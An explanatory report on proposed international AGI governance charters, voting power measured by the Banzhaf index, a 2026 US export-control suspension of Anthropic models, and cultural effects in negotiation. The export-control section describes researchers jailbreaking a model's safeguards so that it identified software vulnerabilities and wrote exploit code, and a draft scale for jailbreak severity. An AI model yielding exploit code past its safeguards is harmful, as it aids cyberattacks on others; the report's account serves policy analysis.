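Washington and Beijing do not have to write their own definition. Both countries have a vote in SC 42, where dozens of others are already working on a common format for incident reports. The two governments could use that format for their alerts and agree privately on who receives them. They would give up some control over the wording and have to wait until late 2027 for the finished standard, but they could start with the draft.

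## Proposed charters for governing AGI and the votes they give each state

No existing body can decide who may build AGI or stop a government that tries. Recent proposals would create one with at least some of that power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that governments build AGI together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they agree not to build superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency that can cut off a country's supply of advanced chips. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for an American standards body to test frontier models before release, and in September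 OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global standards.

| Proposal | Who votes | What happens to those who don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Member governments, weighted by investment | No AI-related trade |
| Scher and colleagues | At first, the United States and China | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action |
| Belfield | Mainly the United States, after consulting allies | No advanced chips |
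| Hassabis | A board of experts, industry and officials | Eventually, no access to the US market |

### Forethought's project and Intelsat

Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found its proposed project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train their own model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training.

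The precedent is Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a shared satellite communications network from 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment. An interim agreement gave the United States most of the votes, but in 1973 members replaced it with a permanent one under which the United States no longer had a majority. Forethought's treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Smaller members might hope to gain votes then, as they did in Intelsat. But AGI might already exist by that time, and a government that largely controlled it would have much less reason to compromise than one with a majority share in a satellite network.

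| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Members only |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including which company gets the contract, what limits to put on the model's values, and when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Nobody could override the United States, because all the other members together hold at most 48% of the votes, but any four founders could block a major decision. The Dutch government, for example, would need three allies to block a deployment.

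The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out the condition about founders. Without it, the United States might be able to take major decisions alone, depending on what "two-thirds" means. Suppose companies have bought the rest of the equity on offer, so that only the founders hold votes so far, with 67 of the 100 points. If "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity, the founders reach it only when they all agree, so even the eight smaller ones each have a veto (assuming equal shares). If it means two-thirds of the votes that exist, the United States has 52 out of 67, or about 78%, and can take every major decision alone.

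Countries that stay out of the project but train no frontier models would be in good standing. They would get AI-related trade, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10% of equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. With 180 such countries, each would get less than 0.03% from the equal half. China could join later and buy equity, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan is not a founder either, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

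The obvious danger is concentrated power, since one project would have a monopoly on AGI and one government would have most of the project's votes. Forethought replies that the United States might otherwise build AGI alone, without giving any other government a say. The note also proposes putting half of the computing power outside the United States and giving leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

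If these safeguards worked, they would constrain the United States more than the voting rules do. But the encryption is proposed only "if technically feasible", and a government that had seized the data centres on its territory might be able to disable the switches. The proposal also compares well with a solo American project. The case for it over well-regulated private companies is weaker, and Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations about that choice.

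### Counting power with the Banzhaf index

In Forethought's ordinary votes, 52% of the equity brings all the power and the other 48% brings none. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of gap between votes and power. It counts how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. To calculate it, list every coalition with enough votes to win. For each one, find the members whose departure would make it lose. These members are critical, and a member's share of power is:

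share = (times this member is critical) ÷ (times all members are critical, added together)

In this example, five members, A to E, have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes. The table shows every coalition that wins with a quota of 51, and which of them still win with a quota of 67.

| Coalition | Votes | Critical at 51 | Critical at 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B | Loses |
| A, C | 55 | A, C | Loses |
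| A, B, C | 80 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 75 | A, B | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 75 | A, B | A, B, E |
| A, C, D | 65 | A, C | Loses |
| A, C, E | 65 | A, C | Loses |
| A, D, E | 60 | A, D, E | Loses |
| A, B, C, D | 90 | A | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | A | A, C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | 60 | B, C, D, E | Loses |
| All five | 100 | Nobody | A |

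Consider A, B and D, who have 75 votes. With a quota of 51, they lose if B leaves, because A and D have only 50. They still win if D leaves, because A and B have 65. B is therefore critical and D is not. With a quota of 67, the loss of either one defeats them. Adding up the columns gives each member's share:

| Member | Votes | Times critical at 51 | Share at 51 | Times critical at 67 | Share at 67 |
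|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| B | 25 | 4 | 16.7% | 6 | 30% |
| C | 15 | 4 | 16.7% | 2 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |
| E | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

With a quota of 51, B has no more power than C despite having ten more votes, because either of them can complete a majority with A. With a quota of 67, B's share of voting power nearly doubles, while C's drops to the level of D and E. If these five states were negotiating a charter, B should argue for the higher quota and C for the lower one, even though each state has the same number of votes under both.

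A's share falls from 50% to 40% at the higher quota, yet A gains a veto, because the other four have only 60 votes between them. At a quota of 51, those four can pass a measure without A, but A needs only B or C to pass one. At 67, A needs at least two partners. The index combines the power to pass measures and the power to block them in one number, so it's worth checking separately who has a veto.

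### Exits, payments and factories

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of governments. If D and E always voted together, B's share at the higher quota would fall from 30% to 20% and C's would rise from 10% to 20%. D and E's combined share would stay at 20%.

The index is also calculated for a fixed membership. If B left and the quota stayed at 67, the remaining four members would have 75 votes, and the loss of any one of them would leave 65 or fewer. Each would then have a veto, and A, which now needs two partners, would need all three. A might concede a good deal to keep B, and the 30% in the table doesn't include the value of B's threat to leave.

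Side payments can change the result too. If B opposes a measure at the higher quota, A needs C, D and E to pass it. Each of these three can demand something in return, such as money, computing time or support in another vote, and B can offer one of them more to refuse. The index doesn't account for these offers and gives each of the three 10% regardless.

Control of technology may matter most. If E had the only factory for the machines that make advanced chips, it could stop an AGI project by refusing to ship them. The Netherlands is close to this position because the Dutch company ASML makes essential lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Forethought lists a refusal to supply such equipment among the threats that could bring the United States to negotiate, along with market bans and a rival "Airbus for AGI". It admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects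 governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Carrying out a threat would also hurt the country that made it, so the threat's value would depend on whether Washington believed that country would go ahead.

### Two vetoes over superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council decides by consensus rather than by weighted vote, so each of the two has a veto and a Banzhaf share of 50%, while every other party has a share of zero. The Council could admit more members, each with its own veto.

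The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of Forethought's threshold and less than developers had already used for models such as DeepSeek-R1. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. A Dutch laboratory would therefore need both American and Chinese approval to train a fairly modest model.

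The Dutch government could request an inspection, recommend an amendment, attend a review conference every three years, and join debates if the Council invited it. But amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them, so the Netherlands would have no vote on changes to a treaty that bound it. Only Council members fund the budget, which might make this more acceptable to some governments.

Companies have no seat. They could keep running existing models and get permission for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But they would have to use a monitored facility for any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would ban research that could make general AI more capable and protect employees who reported violations.

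Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. To leave, a party would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Taiwan could formally stay outside the agreement but accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The two vetoes create a risk of deadlock, which would be most serious when a state is suspected of cheating. Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret data centre in China. The Council can order an inspection with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so China would have to agree to its own inspection. China would also have a say in choosing the inspectors.

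Scher and colleagues' system doesn't depend entirely on the Council. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the agreement's technical staff learned. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think that a small Council can respond faster than a large one, and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

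Deadlock would leave the existing limits in force, which is the right default for an agreement meant to stop something. But a fixed limit may become less strict over time. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. The ban on research should slow this decline. If it didn't, the head of the technical staff could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

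The draft's other answer to deadlock is force. A party could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. These are a last resort, and the draft forbids using them to seize territory or change a regime. A party could act without the Council's permission, and the Council would review the action afterwards. It would presumably do so by consensus, so the United States or China would in effect be judging its own attack.

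The paper cites strikes on Iraq and Iran as military precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack by one Council member on the other would be far more dangerous, and each would know the other was reluctant to attack. The threat is therefore most credible against countries that have no vote. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for the agreement and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

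### An agency with control over chips

In a paper written in September 2024 and published in July 2025, Belfield proposes four institutions that reinforce one another. National regulators would check large training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise their rules and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

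The agency and the chip agreement copy the division of work between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept its safeguards. The AI agency would also help countries share in the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the testing Network and the international AI summits, beginning with simple checks on whether companies follow their published policies. Data centre inspections would come much later. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not agree its inspection model until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

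Critics of the comparison say inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium. Belfield answers that inspectors would monitor training instead, because it needs huge data centres and scarce chips. By 2030 one frontier training run could use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for such facilities.

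He discusses three voting systems for the partnership: consensus, one vote for each state, and the International Monetary Fund's method, which gives every member some votes and adds more for financial contributions. All three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the other members. It would then have 100% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, as it would in ordinary votes under Forethought's proposal.

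The allies could still object or leave, and the partnership needs what they supply. The Dutch government would have no formal vote, but the project could hardly do without ASML's machines. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are similarly important to chip production. Belfield considers a rival project without the United States, though he calls it very much a second-best option. It would be especially hard for the East Asian allies to join because they depend on the United States for their defence against China.

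Technology could also give allies a veto that they lack under the voting rules. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. These chips still require research, and the United States would have to agree to use them. If it did, the Netherlands could prevent a run from starting by refusing approval, regardless of what the charter said about consultation.

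Companies would take part as paid partners and could profit from the models. Belfield thinks nationalising the companies would be too expensive and too likely to end up in court. He compares this arrangement most closely to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor leads the work and allies get different levels of access depending on what they pay. The United States has first access to the aircraft's most advanced capabilities, and he expects it to insist on the same for AI.

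China would probably be outside both the agency and the partnership, which is a serious weakness because an agency that can't inspect one of the two leading AI powers can't reassure anyone about what that power is building. Belfield would prefer an agency that included all the main developers, but he sees three obstacles: general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He replies that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas his agreement would let a country regain access by proving that it complied. The partnership could later negotiate monitoring agreements with rival states.

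This reply assumes that China values the chips enough to accept inspections. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own. But by July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were approaching frontier-class capabilities. China may still want better chips, but it has less reason to make large political concessions to get them. Other excluded countries can now seek AI assistance through the Chinese-led WAICO, which reduces the pressure on them too.

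### An American standards body

Hassabis modeled his proposed AI body on the U.S. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis's body would also get most of its money from industry, partly so that it could afford leading technical staff and enough computing power to test large models.

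The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes the plan at length. The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, and would update the tests every quarter at first. Developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less capable models from start-ups and universities. Hassabis says the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

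No state has a vote in this design. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Because the experts could win any vote by voting together, the power to appoint and remove them would give more influence than any of the non-expert seats. The federal government would also supervise the body.

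Other AI executives responded warmly. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, and Elon Musk called the plan a good starting point. But they disagree on who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the start. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA. On 21 September OpenAI called on the United States to lead an effort to write global technical standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help.

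Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues note that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA within days of his essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The accord six companies signed in September included outside auditors but gave no public body the power to stop a release.

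Hassabis had raised the idea at the G7 summit in June, and even before the essay appeared, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had criticized its weak enforcement, arguing that a voluntary framework is "only a suggestion, not a standard". It pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which can blacklist countries that fail to act against money laundering, and to the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. Brookings also wanted governments and civil society to take part in the process, and rules on how AI companies treat their competitors and customers.

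Hassabis's essay partly addresses enforcement, because passing the tests would eventually become a condition for entering the American market. The voluntary period would give the testers time to find out which tests work. But somebody has to decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, and the companies paying for the body would have an interest in that decision. His plan does less to provide the wider membership that Brookings asked for, and it doesn't address competition.

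The American market also puts limited pressure on foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why they would submit to American approval, since Hassabis had offered only access to that market as an incentive. He has also suggested that developers would value the prestige of having their models tested as frontier systems. Neither would matter much to a Chinese company that lets anyone download its model and earns little in the United States. American companies might have to stop using the model, but users elsewhere could continue using it.

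Hassabis wants the body to work closely with "the international democratic community" and hopes it will lead to a shared global framework. Until then, the Netherlands would have nothing to vote on, although people there would use models that had passed the American test. The Dutch government could press the EU to require separate tests, which AI companies want to avoid. European governments could therefore bargain, for example by offering to accept the American results in return for seats on the board.

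## What gives a delegate power, and what culture adds

Under several of the proposed charters, the Dutch government would have no vote, but it could hold up a project by stopping ASML from shipping its machines. Votes and vetoes are one of six sources of power for a delegate. The others are access to models and computing power, control of the draft and the secretariat, technical staff, the ability to leave or found a rival body, and control of terms. The table shows who is strongest in each.

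| Body | Models and computing power | Draft and secretariat | Technical staff | Votes and vetoes | Leaving or founding a rival | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bodies | Developers | NIST | Developers | Officials decide | Developers can stop cooperating | White House |
| Testing Network | United States | UK coordinates; US guide supplied much of the text | UK, Singapore | Any member can probably block text | US skipped two joint tests | Singapore wrote the grading guide |
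| SC 42 | Little role | US secretariat; project leaders | Large companies | One vote each; over a quarter against blocks | Countries can ignore a standard or back another | Project leaders |
| IPCC | Little role | Authors and chairs | US, Germany, UK | Objectors can force deletions | Governments can refuse to welcome a report | Delegates, word by word |
| AI Safety Report | Developers | Chair and writers | North America, Europe | No government votes | US declined to back it | Writers |
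| UN Dialogue | US and Chinese companies | No text to draft | Governments that can pay | Equal seats, no votes | WAICO is an alternative | Unsettled |
| WAICO | China | China is host and depositary | Probably China | Rules unreported | Members also belong to other bodies | China, as proposer |
| US-China dialogue | Both | Both | Both | Both must agree | Either can stop talking | Each uses its own |
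| Forethought's project | United States | Founders | Hired companies | US majority; four founders can block major decisions | Chip suppliers | Founders |

Inequality between countries is hardest to see where the rules treat them alike. An equal vote in SC 42 gives less influence to a country that can't staff the projects or supply first drafts. Powerful governments give up little by accepting equal seats in the UN Dialogue, because nobody votes there. In the testing Network, Kenya could probably have kept a sentence out of the joint guidance, but it didn't choose the models that the institutes tested.

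A vote also mainly helps a country block a text. Votes in SC 42 could not have restored foreigners' access to the Anthropic models they lost in June 2026.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. There were about 50 partner organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

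At 5:21 p.m. Eastern that Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

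Until then, American export controls on AI had covered chips and tools, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. These controls can treat a foreign employee's use of a model inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a company could break the rules without sending anything abroad. It could even do so without anyone logging in, if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's requests to the model.

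The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. On the other side, the Pentagon's chief information officer,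 Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

The US government restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June it approved Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. But Mythos remained available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the company's other partners, including foreign ones.

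The government lifted the controls on conditions set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it blocks more harmless coding requests too. By the company's account, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the order had treated as inadequate, and found both extremely strong.

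No foreign government had a formal say in any of this. Britain's testing institute, AISI, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Key is worried that British companies building on American models would fall behind their rivals if such orders became frequent. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd said Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without", which is roughly the position ASML gives the Netherlands.

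### Britain loses early access and gets it back

In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to that request. The connection is plausible but unconfirmed, since Anthropic gave no public reason and AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release.

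In October the administration reversed its policy after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles for the change. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain does well on most of the other sources of power. It coordinates the testing Network, helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and has the best-funded testing institute. But none of this entitled it to see an American model. It regained access through a bilateral relationship that Kenya, for example, could not easily copy.

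Power that comes from controlling access has limits too. The June order also cut off American customers, and it gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the ability that alarmed U.S. officials could have got it from Kimi. A threat to cut off access is strongest when a model can do something that no rival can, and that advantage may last only months.

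The dispute also gave Anthropic a chance to influence the terms. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attack would need
- how easily others could find the technique

The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because other models could already do the same thing. A government concerned with the harm itself might drop that criterion and score the finding much higher. Anthropic hopes the framework will become the basis for industry-wide rules and eventually a template for global coordination. If it does, national delegates will receive a scale from companies that would benefit from a high threshold for government action.

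### Interest, political system or culture

People often attribute disagreements between delegations to culture when national interest or political systems would explain them more simply. National interest is what a country stands to gain or lose. Its political system determines who sets the delegate's instructions and who can overrule them. *Culture and Negotiation* (Brett and Crotty, 2007) defines culture as the distinct character of a social group, which appears in its shared values, beliefs and norms.

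Suppose every Chinese expert in a standards meeting supports the same clause, while the Americans argue among themselves. Interests and institutions could explain the difference. Chinese companies might all benefit from the clause, and a state agency can coordinate their position, whereas the American system leaves rival companies to argue for their own positions. To show that culture, such as a Chinese preference for harmony, added anything, an observer would need a case in which interests and institutions were similar and the behaviour still differed.

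The explanations also differ in how long a position should last. A position based on interest should change when the technology or the economy does, and one based on the political system may change after an election. One based on culture should outlast both, because the values of a whole population change slowly.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI safety a federal priority. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, calling safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

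Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his administration turned the institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, his department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models. On 9 October 2026, Trump's task force said developers must report security incidents, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

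American culture cannot have changed direction twice in three years. The election explains most of the 2025 shift but not the 2026 one, because the same president was still in office. The most likely cause of the second shift is that models had become much better at hacking. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models' capabilities to those of nuclear weapons. Politics may also have mattered in the Anthropic case, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

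Neither the testing agreements of 2024 nor the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 was legally binding. A lasting American distrust of regulation might explain this continuity, but the difficulty of passing laws in Congress and the companies' lobbying would explain it equally well without assuming anything about national character.

### What happens when negotiators come from different cultures

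Experiments can separate the effects of culture and interests better than historical cases can, because the researcher decides what each side wants. Many experiments measure "joint gains", the total value that an agreement creates for both sides.

In an invented example, two delegates are negotiating how quickly governments must report AI incidents and how much detail they must give. One delegate values winning on speed at 8 points and winning on detail at 3, and the other values them the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5.5 points, for a total of 11. If each gives way on the issue they care less about, both get 8, for a total of 16. They can only make this trade if they learn what the other side cares about, and either may hide it for fear of giving away too much.

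*Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation* (Brett and Okumura, 1998) reports the best-known experiment, which compared 47 pairs of Americans, 18 pairs of Japanese and 30 mixed pairs in simulated negotiations. The mixed pairs had lower joint gains than either of the other groups. They understood each other's priorities less well and made worse use of the information they did have. They were also less likely to grasp the value of an issue on which their interests were compatible. In a real committee, delegates with the same difficulty could end up arguing over a clause that both countries wanted.

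Brett and Crotty describe a later study, by Adair, Okumura and Brett in 2001, that suggests a reason. Americans tended to ask and answer questions, while Japanese negotiators inferred priorities from the pattern of offers. In mixed pairs, the Japanese adapted to the American style, but the Americans still did not understand their partners' priorities, and joint gains were lower.

Adair and Brett extended this to 236 pairs in 2005. Of these, 102 were from places where people tend to communicate indirectly (Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand), 89 were from countries where people tend to be direct (Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States), and 45 were mixed, with an American and a partner from Japan or Hong Kong. The mixed pairs shared information directly but had trouble turning it into good offers. Both styles worked in the same-culture pairs, and those who started exchanging information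 in the first half of the negotiation did better than those who waited.

In a comparison of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs, early offers were associated with higher joint gains for the Japanese and lower ones for the Americans. A Japanese delegate might make a proposal early to learn how others react, and an American might mistake it for a firm position.

A smaller study by Natlandsmyr and Rognes in 1995 compared 12 Norwegian pairs, 12 Mexican pairs and 6 mixed pairs. The Norwegians reached better joint outcomes than the Mexicans, and the mixed pairs did about as well as the Mexicans. By contrast, mixed pairs of Americans and Japanese had done worse than pairs from either culture. With only six mixed pairs in the 1995 study, one or two unusual negotiations could have changed the result.

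These studies are only partly replications, because the same researchers appear in several of them and some reuse data. *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* notes that a 2007 study reused data from the late 1990s that the researchers had developed for the 2001 study. It also criticises a widely cited 1988 book on Japanese negotiators, which relies on three anecdotes. Independent researchers have repeated few of the experiments.

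General cultural values are also poor predictors. *Culture and negotiation strategy*, by Adair, Brett and colleagues, reports earlier findings on negotiators from the United States, Brazil, Hong Kong, Japan, Russia and France. Researchers had compared five values and norms with the joint gains, and found a direct link only for the norms on sharing information in a negotiation. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a committee, because it is much easier to change how delegates share information than how they feel about hierarchy or individualism.

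### What citizens think about AI

Public opinion on AI also differs between countries. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Overall, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation.

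Emerging economies span several continents and share little culture, so income and expected benefits probably account for much of the gap in trust. This explanation also fits what governments told the UN before the Dialogue, when they put capacity-building first.

The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. The United States nonetheless opposed a global regulator at the Security Council, which suggests that delegates do not simply express their public's feelings. In the median country surveyed, 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, so standards led by either of the two AI powers would probably meet some suspicion abroad.

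### Why diplomats may behave differently

Survey respondents don't commit anyone to a position, but delegates speak under instructions and may have to defend positions they personally dislike. Delegates also choose their careers and learn them alongside colleagues from other countries. Brett and Crotty similarly point out that Chinese managers who choose to work for multinational companies may not share the values researchers attribute to China as a whole. A Japanese delegate with 15 years in standards committees may have more in common with a German counterpart than with a student in Tokyo.

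Delegates also work under different conditions from the people in these simulations, who negotiate one-on-one for a short time and may never meet again. Delegates work in teams, have months to clear up a misunderstanding by email, and expect to need one another's votes later. These conditions should make their losses smaller than those in the experiments, though none of these studies tested diplomats.

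Culture could matter more for delegates because they answer to ministries, companies and sometimes a legislature. Gelfand and Realo varied how far negotiators had to answer to others for their conduct, in one experiment with 102 American students, 36 of them from Asian backgrounds, and another comparing American and Estonian students. In the first, this pressure made individualistic participants more competitive and more collectivist ones more cooperative. Pressure from home might similarly push delegates towards whatever behaviour people there consider normal.

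The causal claim is uncertain even for students, because researchers can't assign someone a nationality the way they assign a payoff. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* acknowledges this limit in its own results, since wealth, social status and language vary between countries along with culture. A mixed pair may do worse partly because one person is working in a second language.

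### Where culture can still affect a standard

Culture is most likely to affect how delegates understand words they think they share. In a 1998 study, Tinsley and Pillutla gave American and Hong Kong negotiators the same instruction to cooperate. The Americans took it to mean getting the largest total gain, while the Hong Kong negotiators aimed for an equal result. Under a charter that requires members to cooperate on computing power, one delegate might want to send chips where they would be most useful, while another might expect each country to get a similar share.

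How directly delegates state objections affects how a chair judges consensus. A delegate who says that a clause "may need further study" might mean that their country will vote against it, but a chair used to blunt objections could record agreement. In SC 42, the formal vote later corrects some of these mistakes. The testing Network appears to have no such vote, so a polite objection there is more likely to go unrecorded.

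Ideas of harm also differ, as the testing institutes' graders found, although law and culture are hard to separate here. Brett and Crotty cite evidence that Westerners tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and East Asians by the situation. After an incident, an American official might ask which company was at fault, while a Chinese counterpart might ask what conditions led to it. This is speculative, and two officials who feared blame might both prefer the second question. An incident form could include both questions.

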